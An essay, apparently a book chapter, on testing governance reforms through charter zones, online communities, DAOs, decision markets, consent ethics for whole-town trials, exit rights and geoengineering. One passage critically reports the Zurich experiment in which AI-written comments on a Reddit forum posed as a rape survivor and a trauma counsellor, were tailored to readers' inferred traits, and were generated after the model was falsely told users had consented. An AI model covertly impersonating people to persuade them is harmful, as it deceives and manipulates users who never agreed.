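Some of a zone's advantages would remain even if every place adopted its rules. If its courts settle a dispute in two months instead of four years, firms save money, and they would still save it if every court were as fast. A zone's growth combines these gains with others that come only from being more attractive than other places. Próspera's low taxes and faster courts might each attract a software firm, and we can't tell from the firm's arrival which mattered.

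Researchers can partly separate the effect of a zone's rules from the effect of firms moving there by tracing where each firm came from and what happened to the jobs it left behind. They can also follow firms that were already there when the rules changed, since relocation cannot explain any improvement in those firms' output. Romer chose a sparsely settled site to avoid coercion, but such a site has hardly any existing firms to follow.

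A zone may also rely on the rules it claims to improve on. When a firm in Próspera chooses a foreign regulatory framework, it benefits from the work of officials elsewhere who wrote the framework and test it on their own population, and somebody has to keep doing that work. Patients who travel to Roatán for an experimental therapy can go home to an ordinary hospital if it harms them, and insurers or taxpayers who had no part in the experiment will pay for their treatment. If every country adopted Próspera's medical rules, those costs would fall on the countries using the rules, and a trial on one island would have recorded very few of them.

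## Online communities, virtual worlds and DAOs as test sites for governance

The owner of an online forum or game server can drop a failed rule the same day, while Honduras still doesn't know what it will owe for closing one zone. Results also come quickly, because unhappy members leave within days. Thousands of these communities run on the same software and face much the same problems, so researchers can compare them more easily than towns. The software also keeps records, and *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* used those from more than 20,000 Minecraft servers to follow how communities' rules changed. It is harder to judge how far a result from a game applies to a town.

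### How rules develop on Minecraft servers

In Minecraft, players build with blocks in a shared world. Amateurs run most of the servers that host these worlds. An administrator starts with complete control and hardly any rules, and soon has to deal with vandals, thieves and an overloaded computer. Administrators respond by installing small programs that enforce rules. One program creates private storage that other players can't rob, and another logs every change to the world so that the administrator can trace vandals.

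Frey and Sumner (2019), in *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, contacted 370,000 servers several times a day between 2014 and 2016. Most had disconnected, closed within a month or failed to report their rules in full, leaving 5,216 to study. They judged a server's success by its core group, the players who came back at least once a week for four weeks. Most servers failed by that standard, and only 35% of administrators attracted a core group larger than themselves.

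Among servers meant for many players, those with more rules, covering more kinds of problem, tended to have larger core groups. Small servers gained little or nothing from extra rules. Larger servers also had more rules that strengthened the administrator. Frey and Sumner suggest that players must like strong administrators, since they could easily go elsewhere, and they link this to Nozick's idea that rulers who compete for subjects will govern better. Their figures support this suggestion only weakly, because rules that strengthened the administrator had no clear relation to the size of the core group.

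Frey and Sumner acknowledge that their study is entirely correlational. Administrators may add rules because many players, including vandals, have arrived, or a charismatic administrator may both attract players and write many rules.

### Posted rules in a science forum

Online communities can test a rule's effect by applying it at random. In 2016, J. Nathan Matias ran such an experiment with the moderators of r/science, a Reddit forum with 13.5 million subscribers. The forum's roughly 1,200 volunteer moderators had removed about 52% of newcomers' comments in the month before the experiment. For 29 days, Matias pinned the forum's rules to the top of randomly chosen discussions, and the moderators adjusted their pages so that they could not see which ones. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) reports that, across 2,190 discussions,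 the notice increased newcomers' comments by 70% on average and made each one 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules.

The moderators may still have ended up with more work. If a set of discussions would have drawn 100 newcomer comments without the notice, moderators would have removed 52 of them. With the notice, the same discussions would draw 170, and moderators would remove 44%, or about 75. Matias also could not tell whether the notice changed how people behaved or which people chose to comment, because his software recorded only those who commented.

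The effect varied even within the forum. In his first analysis, Matias (2016) found that the notice raised newcomers' comments by 59% in ordinary discussions but cut them by 65.5% in question-and-answer sessions with prominent scientists. This is a reason for caution in applying the result to town meetings where residents question officials, since these resemble the question-and-answer sessions at least as much as the ordinary discussions.

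In a later experiment, *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) recruited 520 Americans to discuss politics in six new private Reddit groups for four weeks. They reminded members of two groups to stay civil, paid members of two others $2 for each day they commented, and left the last two alone. Payment narrowed the gap between talkative and silent members. The reminders had no detectable effect on that gap or on how hostile the comments were. This result and the earlier study's can both be right, because these groups were already polite and had no stream of unruly newcomers. With only two groups for each treatment, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

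### Two copies of a fantasy world

Game designers can make an exact copy of a society before anyone enters it, which no town's panel can do. Castronova, Bell and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of the Law of Demand in a Virtual World*, built a fantasy game set in Shakespeare's London and made a second copy that differed only in the price of a healing potion. Merchants sold it for 15 gold pieces in the first world and 30 in the second. Forty-three students played, each assigned to a world by the last digit of their Social Security number, and they did not know there were two.

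Over a month, students in the world with cheap potions bought an average of 27.1 each, and those in the world with expensive potions bought 15.4, or 43% fewer. Demand fell by about 0.43% for each 1% rise in price, which is typical of real goods. The software showed how many potions the merchants had left but not who had bought them, so Castronova and colleagues could not run a full test of statistical significance. They estimate that the gap could be due to chance only if purchases varied enormously between students.

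Castronova (2008), in *Virtual Worlds as Petri Dishes*, wants to move on to experiments with whole virtual societies. The potion test was a sensible start, because there would be no point in continuing if players ignored prices. It was also easy to pass, since economists have found that even pigeons respond to prices. Most of the students were men taking courses about video games, and none of them needed the game's gold to pay rent. If players accepted a 25-hour week in a game, the invented town would learn very little about how its nurses would respond to one.

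### The elected council of EVE Online

Since 2008, players of the space game EVE Online have elected a Council of Stellar Management to represent them to its Icelandic maker, CCP Games. The company has gone back to the name Fenris Creations, according to Bleeding Cool's *EVE FanFest 2026 Reveals Multiple New Additions Across The Board* (2026). At first, the council relayed complaints. By 2011, according to Engadget's *EVE Online's sixth CSM election results are in* (2011), the company was asking it for advice on ideas and on what to develop first.

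CCP Games' *CSM 20* (2025) explains that players rank up to ten candidates, and votes pass down the list when a candidate is eliminated or has more votes than needed to win. Turnout reached a record 59,109 in 2012, according to *Fun Facts About CSM 16 Election Results* (2021). CCP Games' *Here's Your CSM 20!* (2025) gives 49,870 for 2025, the second-highest ever, but every account that voted also received a free ship. In 2026 turnout fell to 32,675. These totals count accounts, and one player can own several.

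Wilhelm2451 (2026), in *Introducing Your CSM21 Representatives*, reports that 6,470 accounts in the 2026 election cast the exact ballot that one alliance, Goonswarm, had recommended. That was a fifth of the votes, and the alliance won three of the ten elected seats. Under this system a candidate needs about one eleventh of the votes, here about 2,970, so those ballots could fill two seats and the third needed support from other voters. If each player had voted for ten candidates and the ten with the most votes had won, a bloc that size might have taken nearly all the seats.

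The company chooses two more members from the candidates who finished 11th to 20th. It can ignore the council's advice, and Wilhelm2451, a Goonswarm member, complains that it often does. The council has never had to tax anyone, but its survival is good evidence that people will keep voting for representatives who can only advise, at least when voting takes a few minutes.

### One vote in a DAO

A *DAO*, or decentralised autonomous organisation, gives its voters direct control of money. Code enforces its rules and manages its treasury on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and no single owner can edit. Members vote with tokens that they can buy and sell, usually with one vote per token.

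In July 2024, Compound, a service for lending cryptocurrency, held a vote on moving 499,000 of its tokens, worth about $24 million, from its treasury into an investment scheme run by a group called the Golden Boys, who wanted the transfer. Under Compound's rules at the time, a member with the backing of 25,000 tokens could submit a proposal with the exact code to carry it out. After two days the software recorded how many votes each account held, and voting opened for three days. To pass, a proposal needed a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour. If it passed, there was a further two-day wait before anyone could run the code.

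The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. There were 10 million tokens, so turnout was 13%, and the winning votes represented less than 7% of all tokens. Opponents called the proposal a raid on the treasury, but the code treated the vote like any other majority. During the final delay, the two sides negotiated, and the group withdrew the proposal in return for a plan to share some of Compound's income with token holders.

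Votes in other DAOs are concentrated too. The analysis firm Chainalysis reported in 2022 that, across ten large DAOs, less than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger et al., 2023) studied 21 DAOs and found the same pattern, along with much pointless voting. These figures may overstate or understate the concentration, because one account may belong to an exchange that holds tokens for thousands of customers, and one rich person may use many accounts.

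More recent votes look similar. In December 2025, holders of about 125 million Uniswap tokens approved a large change to the exchange's finances, and holders of 742 tokens opposed it. Turnout was again about an eighth of all tokens. In April 2025, a member of the Arbitrum DAO paid roughly $10,000 to rent votes attached to about $6.5 million of tokens and used them in a committee election. Someone who rents votes briefly has very little at stake, which weakens the argument for token voting that people with the most money at stake will vote most carefully.

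### The DAO of 2016 and rules meant to be final

The first famous DAO, called The DAO, was an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain that raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, in spring 2016. Under its terms, the code took precedence over any description of it in words. In June an attacker found that the code paid out money before reducing the account's balance. By requesting more withdrawals before the balance was updated, the attacker took 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million.

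Another part of the code stopped the attacker from spending the ether for about a month, while Ethereum's users argued over what to do. Some said the attacker had only done what the code allowed, and that a ledger people could rewrite whenever they disliked a result was worth little. Others said no investor had knowingly agreed to let someone take the money this way. In an informal poll weighted by ether, a large majority favoured reversing the theft, though only about one twentieth of all ether took part. In July most of the network adopted new software that moved the money to where investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and kept using the old record, now called Ethereum Classic. Such a split is called a *fork*.

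The code's results had been final only while most of the people running the network were willing to leave them alone. They had no agreed procedure for overriding those results, so they had to invent one in a few weeks. The question of whether to undo a theft came up twice in 2025. After thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit, some people called for another reversal, but Ethereum's developers considered it unworkable because the money was already moving. On Sui, a newer blockchain, the network's operators froze about $160 million of stolen money, and a vote then approved recovering it.

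The fork also let each side keep the rules it wanted, because everyone who held ether before the split owned coins on both versions afterwards. No town could offer its dissenters the same choice. The invented town, for example, can't copy its hospital and let half the residents keep the old one. If its software paid wages by a formula that nobody could suspend, a mistake in the formula would affect people's ability to pay rent before the council had agreed on who could stop it.

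### Quadratic funding

Online groups have also tried out new ways to share public money. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed *quadratic funding* in 2018 with the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. People donate to projects, and a central fund tops up each project until its total equals

(√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)²,

where each c is one person's donation. If 16 people give $1 each to a playground, it receives (16 × 1)² = $256, of which the fund pays $240. If one person gives $16 to a statue, it receives (√16)² = $16 and the fund pays nothing.

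The formula is meant to keep people from giving too little to things everyone shares, which happens because each person counts only their own benefit. Let S be the sum of the square roots of the donations. One more dollar from a person who has given c raises the project's total by about S/√c dollars, so she stops giving when a further dollar spent on the project is worth only √c/S to her. Adding √c/S over all the donors gives S/S = 1, so a further dollar spent on the project is worth one dollar to all of them together. Economists regard this as the right level of spending.

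The proof assumes that the fund never runs out, that nobody minds where its money comes from, that donors act separately, and that each donor is one person. If the statue's admirer opens 16 accounts and gives $1 from each, the statue gets $256 as well. Gitcoin, which has used the method since 2019 to pay for open-source software, therefore checks donors' identities and gives less weight to people whose donations follow the same pattern. Its fund is fixed, so it also has to scale the payments down. In 2025 it closed the division that built its grant software, and its autumn round combined quadratic funding with other methods. These changes are better evidence about Gitcoin's finances than about the formula. To judge the formula, researchers would need to compare the projects funded under it with those a committee would have funded with the same money.

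### Decision markets

In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed that voters choose a measure of success and betting markets then choose the policies, a system he calls *futarchy*. For the town, traders in one market would bet on average household income in three years if the council adopts the scheme, and traders in a second market would bet on the same figure if it does not. If the prices settle at $32,000 and $30,000, the council adopts the scheme, and traders in the second market get their money back. People who know that nurses are planning to leave can profit by trading on that knowledge.

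MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, has used markets to make decisions since late 2023. For each proposal it opens two markets in its own token. Trades in the first count only if the proposal passes, and trades in the second only if it fails. MetaDAO adopts the proposal if the token's average price over several days is sufficiently higher in the first market. The token price is a natural target for MetaDAO because all its members own the token. A town has no comparable measure. Household income, for example, would leave out residents' freedom to refuse a shift at work.

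In a larger trial in 2025, the Optimism Foundation, which supports another blockchain network, let traders using play money pick five projects for grants of 100,000 tokens each, while its usual grants council chose separately. The traders forecast how much each project would increase the money deposited on the network over about three months, and their forecasts proved much too high. This is weak evidence against futarchy, because play money gives people little reason to be careful, and the dollar value of the deposits rose and fell with cryptocurrency prices. The trial could test forecasts of growth but not the effect of the grants, because it had no estimate of what would have happened to each project without one.

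Even with real money, the town's markets would have a problem. If traders expect the council to adopt the scheme only when the economy is booming, the first price will be higher than the other because of the boom, even if the scheme does nothing.

### What carries over to a town

*Institutional similarity drives cultural similarity among online communities* describes Minecraft players as moving easily between servers, and Frey and Sumner add that players keep their names, and so can keep their friends, when they move. A harsh administrator therefore soon loses the server's players, while a harsh council may keep its residents for decades because they have mortgages and elderly parents nearby. Members of online communities also chose to join, often because they like experiments. People don't grow up in a DAO, share a river with it or go to prison for breaking its rules, and the worst an administrator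 can usually do is ban someone. Online results are therefore no guide to most of the town's scheme.

The town has some advantages over online communities. Its register of residents makes it harder for one person to vote 16 times or split a donation among 16 accounts.

Frey and Sumner answer the general doubt about applying online findings offline by arguing that servers, fisheries and pastures all face the problem of keeping people from ruining something they share. That seems right for findings that don't depend on easy exit. Newcomers deciding whether to speak may wonder what the regulars will tolerate, whether they are in a forum or at a residents' meeting. Researchers could test this by publishing the effect they expect from the online results, then randomly choosing which of a few hundred meetings open with posted rules. They should include both hobby clubs, which people can leave easily,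 and housing associations, which they can't. If posting the rules works in the clubs but not in the associations, easy exit probably mattered to the Reddit result.

Online groups could also vary how much people lose by leaving, for instance by comparing new players with those who have spent years on one server. *Independently testing prosocial interventions* describes how moderators and members can help design experiments like these. Involving them takes longer than experimenting on people without telling them, as researchers did when they tested AI-written arguments on Reddit users. Experiments with simulated agents would be quicker still, but the agents wouldn't have years of involvement to lose by leaving.

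The failures may be more useful to the town than the successes. People attack the rules on blockchains ingeniously because they can get rich by doing so, and they have found faults that the designers missed. The council could put a working copy of its register online before any resident's wages depend on it, and pay anyone who finds a way to claim credit for care they never gave.

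## Consent, exit and people who never agreed to take part

The council of the invented town volunteered for the scheme, but the nurse whose week it will cut to 25 hours did not. The council could claim a right to include her on three grounds. With *informed consent*, she agrees to take part after learning the trial's purpose, its risks and her alternatives. *Permission from representatives* comes from someone who speaks for a group, such as a mayor or a village elder. *Democratic authorisation* comes from an elected body that passes the trial as an ordinary law, which binds even people who voted against it.

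OpenResearch asked every participant in its basic income trial for consent, while Finland passed a law that made participation in its trial compulsory. Informed consent is almost impossible to get when a trial changes a whole town.

### Why a whole town cannot give informed consent

The nurse can refuse to fill in a survey. She can't refuse to live in a town where employers pay wages into a common fund and shops close when their staff run out of hours. If the council needed everyone's consent, a single refusal would stop the trial. Suppose the town has 8,000 adults and each of them, independently, has a 99.9% chance of agreeing. The chance that they all agree is

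0.999^8000 ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,000. The council could excuse people who refuse, but it would then be testing the scheme on volunteers, and the people it excused would still feel the effects on local jobs and prices.

Medical researchers have the same problem in *cluster randomised trials*, which randomly assign whole villages, schools or hospitals to a treatment. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012), the main international guidance, says researchers should ask each participant for consent before the treatment reaches that person. An ethics committee may waive consent only if the research would not be feasible otherwise and poses no more than minimal risk, meaning the risks of daily life. Even if the committee waives consent for the treatment, researchers may still need consent to collect data.

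Weijer and colleagues call a person who speaks for a group, such as a school principal, a *gatekeeper*. A gatekeeper may let the group into a trial if the role carries that authority and the members recognise it, but may not consent on behalf of individual members. We normally let one adult decide for another only when the other person cannot decide for herself and the decision-maker knows her values well. A town's 10,000 residents can decide for themselves, and the mayor does not know each of their values well. Researchers should also consult the community when a trial may substantially affect it, though they need not take its advice.

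The town could hardly hold its trial under these rules. It could not feasibly get everyone's consent, and a committee could not waive consent because a scheme that changes people's pay and working hours poses more than minimal risk.

Weijer and colleagues wrote their guidance for health research, and critics doubt that it suits government programmes. According to *Revising ethical guidance for the evaluation of programmes and interventions*, there is little wrong with randomising the order in which places receive a programme if all of them will get it anyway and they cannot all get it at once. Some researchers, according to *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement* (Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues, 2025), would limit ethics committees to reviewing what researchers themselves do, such as collecting data, because the government would run its programme regardless. Weijer and the statistician Monica Taljaard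 reply that a government is not running its programme as usual when it randomises provinces to help researchers evaluate it. Their reply fits the invented town better than the argument for limiting review does, since without the trial nobody there would live under the scheme.

Researchers often run trials without consent and don't explain why. *Informed Consent in Pragmatic Trials*, a survey of trials published between 2014 and 2019, found that 85% had obtained consent. Cluster trials were less likely to have obtained it, even when researchers treated people individually and could more easily have asked them. Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues (2026) reviewed trials in which every place eventually switches to the new treatment, on a randomly chosen date. Among those that reported on patients' consent, almost half had waived it or not obtained it. In Mexico, researchers randomised 74 pairs of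 areas to test a public health insurance programme, and BMJ's *Unnatural experiments* (2019) notes that the published results mention neither consent nor an ethics committee.

Asking representatives for permission also raises problems. Researchers interviewed for *Researchers' perceptions of ethical challenges in cluster randomized trials* had trouble working out who could speak for a municipality or a social group, and how far that person's authority went. The invented town has an elected council, so it may be easier to identify who can speak for it.

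### MacKay's argument for experiments without consent

Ontario asked every participant for consent to its basic income trial, which it later cancelled. The government could have introduced a basic income by law without asking any of them. MacKay and Chakrabarti (2019), in *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent*, ask why a government should need more permission to try out a policy than to impose it.

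MacKay and Chakrabarti conclude that a government policy experiment often doesn't need the consent of the people it affects. They build on work by the bioethicists Luke Gelinas, Alan Wertheimer and Franklin Miller, who hold that consent mainly protects autonomy, a person's right to control certain parts of her own life. A surgeon needs consent because the patient's body is hers to control. A hospital can compare two disinfectant soaps without asking patients, because they never had a right to choose its soap. MacKay and Chakrabarti apply this reasoning to governments. If a legitimate government has the right to decide welfare policy, no resident has a veto over it, so an experiment with that policy does not override any choice that was hers to make.

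They set two conditions for experimenting without consent. The institution that authorises the experiment must have the right to make policy on the matter, so a ministry may not test what only the legislature can decide. Researchers must also collect data without infringing anyone's autonomy, so they may need consent for blood samples or questions about household spending even if the policy itself needs none. An experiment that fails these conditions may still be acceptable if consent is impracticable, the infringement is minor and the knowledge is valuable enough to outweigh it.

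This is their view of what would be right if officials behaved well. In actual regulations, they would require consent wherever practicable, partly because asking protects people and helps keep the public's trust. Consent counts as impracticable if obtaining it would cost too much or bias the result.

They think an American pilot meets even these stricter rules. In 2011 and 2012 it gave 7,500 households on food assistance an extra 30 cents for each dollar of benefits they spent on certain fruit and vegetables. Nobody asked the households for consent first, and four to six months after joining, only 62% of them said they had heard of the pilot. But Congress had authorised such pilots, the data came from purchase records and voluntary surveys, and asking for consent would have selected people who already liked vegetables.

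MacKay and Chakrabarti are less sure about a 1997 malaria trial in Pakistan. Researchers divided 60 villages into nine sectors and had the insides of homes in some sectors sprayed with a new insecticide. Village elders agreed, but individual householders did not give consent. People have strong rights over who enters their homes, so the government may have had no right to order the spraying, and entering without consent may be more than a minor infringement.

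One objection to MacKay and Chakrabarti's argument is that residents have political rights, so a government may need their agreement. The two reply that a right to vote is not a right of veto, and that someone who voted against a sales tax still has to pay it. A critic might also say that a government may impose a policy to help people but not to produce knowledge. MacKay and Chakrabarti answer that governments need to know which policies work in order to help anybody.

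Random assignment raises a separate worry about equality. In 2010, New York City used a lottery to decide which applicants at risk of homelessness would get help from a prevention programme, and critics objected. In *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs*, MacKay (2018) discusses this trial and proposes a principle of *policy equipoise*, which requires that experts reasonably disagree about which policy in the trial is better for participants. Experts must also be unsure whether any of those policies is worse than the one participants are entitled to.

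It is unclear whether the town's scheme would satisfy this principle. Two economists who have studied a policy and reached different conclusions reasonably disagree, but the town's panel does not know whether nurses will stay. If not knowing were enough to satisfy the principle, a scheme would become easier to impose the less anyone understood it, which would be strange.

The argument from ordinary law is also weaker when one place bears all the risk. Legislators who pass a national law usually have to live under it, and so do the voters who elected them. If the national parliament authorises a trial in the town, it puts the risk on a tiny share of the population. The council probably needs that authorisation, because towns rarely control labour law. Holding a local referendum as well would give the people at risk more say, though the nurse could still lose the vote.

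### Leaving and complaining

If the nurse cannot stop the scheme, she may still be able to leave it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a worsening organisation by leaving, which he called *exit*, or by trying to change it from within, which he called *voice*. Each can help the other. For example, managers take a complaint more seriously from somebody who might leave. But exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained most had switched to the roads, and the government covered the railways' losses, so the managers felt little pressure from complaints or lost customers.

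The same could happen in the town. If the residents who most dislike the scheme move away in the first year, council meetings will become calmer even though the scheme hasn't changed.

Low departure figures are also hard to interpret. Suppose moving would cost the nurse $6,000 and the scheme has three years to run. She gains by leaving only if staying would cost her more than $2,000 a year. If every resident loses $1,900 a year and faces the same moving cost, nobody will leave, and the panel may mistake this for contentment. It could check by offering to pay the full moving costs of a few hundred randomly chosen residents and counting how many accept.

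Some political theorists put far more weight on exit. Chandran Kukathas (1992), in *Are there any Cultural Rights?*, argues that a community may live by its own rules, even harsh ones, as long as its members are free to leave. He later pictured a free society as an archipelago of such communities in "a sea of mutual toleration" (quoted in Fagan, 2006, *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'*). In this view, the freedom to leave is an individual's only fundamental right, and the state should not judge how a community treats the members who stay. Nozick's framework also relies largely on the freedom to leave to protect people.

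The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In some communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and grow up expecting to obey. A woman of thirty with four children, no income and no friends outside the community can hardly use her right to leave, and children cannot leave at all. Fagan similarly distinguishes having the right from being able to exercise it.

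Okin used Hirschman's ideas to analyse marriage in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). A wife who would be poor after a divorce has less influence at home than a husband who would not, even if neither ever mentions divorce. In a trial, residents who can leave easily may likewise get most of the council's attention when it revises the rules.

Kukathas could answer that a state with the power to inspect every community would be more dangerous than a few oppressive communities. This is a serious argument for religious minorities that want to be left alone, but a much weaker excuse for a government that designed or approved the community. Parekh, who disagrees with Okin about minority cultures, warns against assuming that people who follow a custom are trapped. He describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly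 to change how boys treated them. Researchers should therefore ask people why they stay.

In *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), Kukathas accepts that a person's right to leave a group depends on the group, her position in it and the society she would enter.

| What makes leaving costly | Example | What could reduce the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Property | A couple can sell their flat only at a loss | A promise to buy homes at the pre-trial price |
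| Family | A woman's husband wants to stay with the children | Housing and legal advice for a partner who leaves alone |
| Skills | A school-leaver has trained for a job that exists only under the scheme | Qualifications that other towns accept |
| Debt | A shopkeeper must repay the town fund before moving | The same repayment terms after a move |
| Lost ties outside | A nurse's old hospital has filled her post | A right to return to the old job |

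Money can reduce some of these costs, but it can't do much about losing family. Courts do not always protect people who leave without any property. In 1970, in *Hofer v. Hofer*, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against former members of a Hutterite colony, a religious community that owned everything in common. The colony had expelled them for joining another church, and they wanted a share of its assets.

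### Children who grow up in a trial

The children of the kibbutz founders grew up in a communal life that only their parents had chosen. For much of the twentieth century, most kibbutzim raised children in communal houses, where kibbutz staff cared for them and they slept alongside others of their own age. They usually spent a few hours a day with their parents. The founders hoped to free women from domestic work and to bring up children as equals.

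In 1994 the psychologist Abraham Sagi and his colleagues published a comparison of fewer than 50 kibbutz infants. All spent their days in communal care, but some slept in the children's house and others slept at home. About 80% of those who slept at home were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 48% of those who slept communally. The sample was small and the infants were not randomly assigned, but the comparison suggests that communal sleeping harmed attachment and shared daytime care did not.

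Nearly all kibbutzim had given up communal sleeping for children by the late 1990s. Many of the mothers who pressed for the change had slept in children's houses themselves. As with Mill's breakdown, their objections are strong evidence because they went against their upbringing. But they came after two generations of children had grown up in these houses. A three-year trial would have ended before any of its infants could describe what sleeping there was like.

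Parents usually decide for young children, and no trial of family life could go ahead otherwise. But their permission is weaker than consent, because they may share the designers' hopes. The legal scholar Janet Halley also argues that a culture shapes the children raised in it, so even an adult who later chooses to stay does so with preferences the community gave her.

No upbringing is neutral, but organisers can try to keep other ways of life open to children. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have asked the children, since one who wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut might lose the chance. Kibbutz children had an advantage because they stayed in school longer and most then served in the army with other Israelis.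 The invented town should make sure its schools' qualifications are valid elsewhere and ask older children for their views. It should also interview the younger ones once they are adults, including those who have moved away.

### Crawfish Rock, Toronto and a Reddit forum

A trial can also affect people who are not part of it, whom some writers on research ethics call *research bystanders*. Goldstein and colleagues discuss a trial in which researchers release mosquitoes. Under the Ottawa rules, people who give blood samples for the study are participants, but people who are only bitten by the released mosquitoes are not. Goldstein and colleagues want the next version of the rules to define bystanders and specify what protection researchers owe them.

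In Crawfish Rock, the Honduran village beside Próspera, some people got jobs in the zone. Others feared losing their homes, because the law allowed the state to expropriate land for such zones, though the company said it would never use this power. Honduras did not hold a local referendum, since the law exempted thinly populated areas. The company held meetings and pointed to villagers who supported the project, while local leaders complained that they had learned what it was only after its approval. Their protests became part of the national campaign that ended in the law's repeal. The villagers are not parties to the company's claim against Honduras, although as taxpayers they would help pay any award. A village that relies on the zone for wages or water will also find it hard to object openly.

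In Toronto, the people affected had more chance to object before anything was built. In 2017, Waterfront Toronto, a public agency set up by three levels of government, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan Quayside, a 12-acre district with almost no residents. Sidewalk proposed timber buildings, heated pavements and sensors that would record how people used the streets. The main burden would therefore have fallen on future residents and on anybody who walked through, and pedestrians would have had no way to negotiate over being recorded.

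Sidewalk and the agency consulted thousands of people, but critics said the company had too much control over the questions. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as Sidewalk's adviser in 2018 because the company would not guarantee that everyone collecting data would anonymize it immediately. In 2019 the company published a plan of about 1,500 pages that extended well beyond the original site. A civil liberties group sued, and residents formed a campaign to block the project. The agency then made Sidewalk return to the original 12 acres and accept public control of the data. Sidewalk withdrew in May 2020, blaming economic uncertainty in the pandemic. The objectors may not have caused its departure, but they had already changed the plan, which they could do because the agency had not yet approved it.

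Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers did not tell members about the AI or give them a chance to refuse. Some of the accounts posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another AI model guessed the reader's age, sex and politics from earlier posts so that the argument could suit that person. The researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

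A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators learned of the study only afterwards and told members in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The researchers argued that telling participants would have spoiled the experiment and that the findings mattered because others could use AI to persuade people in secret. In an early draft, they reported that the AI comments were several times as persuasive as human ones. They could instead have recruited volunteers who agreed to talk with a mixture of people and machines. The experiment would have been somewhat less realistic, but nobody would have confided in an AI posing as a rape survivor.

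MacKay's argument does not support the researchers in Zurich, since a university has no right to rule over a forum. It offers Sidewalk little support either, unless an elected body had authorised the sensors. Honduras's elected Congress did authorise the zones, but the dispute over whether it acted lawfully shows how much the argument depends on a government's legitimacy.

### When there is nowhere left to go

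If a town's trial succeeds and hundreds of other towns volunteer, their consent gives nobody a right to include the towns that refuse. A person who agrees to an experiment can waive her own rights but not her neighbour's, however well the experiment turns out.

Global adoption also removes exit as a safeguard. Kukathas argued that people are free to leave only if a wider society will take them in. Global adoption would leave no such society, so he could not use the freedom to leave to justify it. Hirschman noticed a milder version of this problem. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives among people who attended the public one, so nobody can fully leave an institution that shapes a whole society. When people cannot leave, they can only voice their objections, and officials no longer need to worry about losing them.

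Majority vote is the usual way to settle such questions, and it justifies an arrangement much better than a designer's forecast does, especially if voters can repeal the arrangement later. But the same minority may lose every vote. For a worldwide arrangement, it also matters whose majority counts, because most of the world's people could approve something that nearly everybody in fifty countries opposes. Children not yet born can't vote at all, though they will live under the result longer than anyone who did.

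Governments could compensate the losers. If 60% of people gain $5,000 a year and 40% lose $4,000, each winner can pay about $2,670 to cover the losses in full and still gain about $2,330. This works for income if officials can measure the losses, though people would have reason to exaggerate them. It works less well for the nurse if she objects to software telling her when to work. Paying her the amount she would have demanded to agree is fairer than paying her nothing, but she still had no chance to refuse.

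The remaining answer is to leave some regions out. In a country of 20 million, a region of one million could keep the old rules, train its own doctors and take in people who dislike the new rules. Coverage would stop at 95%, so adoption would no longer be global in the strict sense. The new rules would still affect the region. If the other 95% cut their hours, nurses would cost more there too, and the richest residents elsewhere might move in to avoid contributing to the common fund. The region might also become so poor that few objectors could bear to live there. The country would have to guarantee its funding and require it to admit newcomers, and children born there would need the same right to leave as children born under the scheme.

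## Changes that cannot be tried in one place first

The invented town can try its scheme while the rest of the country carries on as before. Some changes can't be tested this way, because they spread across the world whatever their designers intend, or because they bring no benefit until every country joins. Even where a local trial is possible, the failure people fear may be too rare to show up in it, or so irreversible that nobody could act on what they learned.

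### Cooling the whole planet

*Stratospheric aerosol injection* would release sulphur dioxide or a similar substance high in the atmosphere, where it forms tiny particles that reflect some sunlight into space. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. A cautious government might want to try it over one region or in a small dose first.

In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and three colleagues argued that neither would work. Winds carry the particles too far for a regional trial. In their simulations, injections over the Arctic cooled the atmosphere as far south as the latitude of Cairo and weakened the summer monsoon in Africa and Asia.

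The effect of a small dose of sulphur would be lost among ordinary variations in the weather. Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991, and the planet cooled by about half a degree Celsius the next year. Two later eruptions of 1.5 to 2 million tonnes each had no measurable effect on the climate. Early results would also exaggerate what each later tonne could do, because in a long programme new sulphur makes the particles already in the air grow, and larger particles cool the planet less effectively.

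Robock and his colleagues concluded that a useful test would need a large dose for about ten years. The dose they considered, 5 million tonnes a year, could reduce summer rain in Africa and Asia and threaten the food and water of more than two billion people. In their view, such a test would amount to using the technique. Stopping it suddenly would also be dangerous, because the warming it had masked would return much faster than ordinary global warming.

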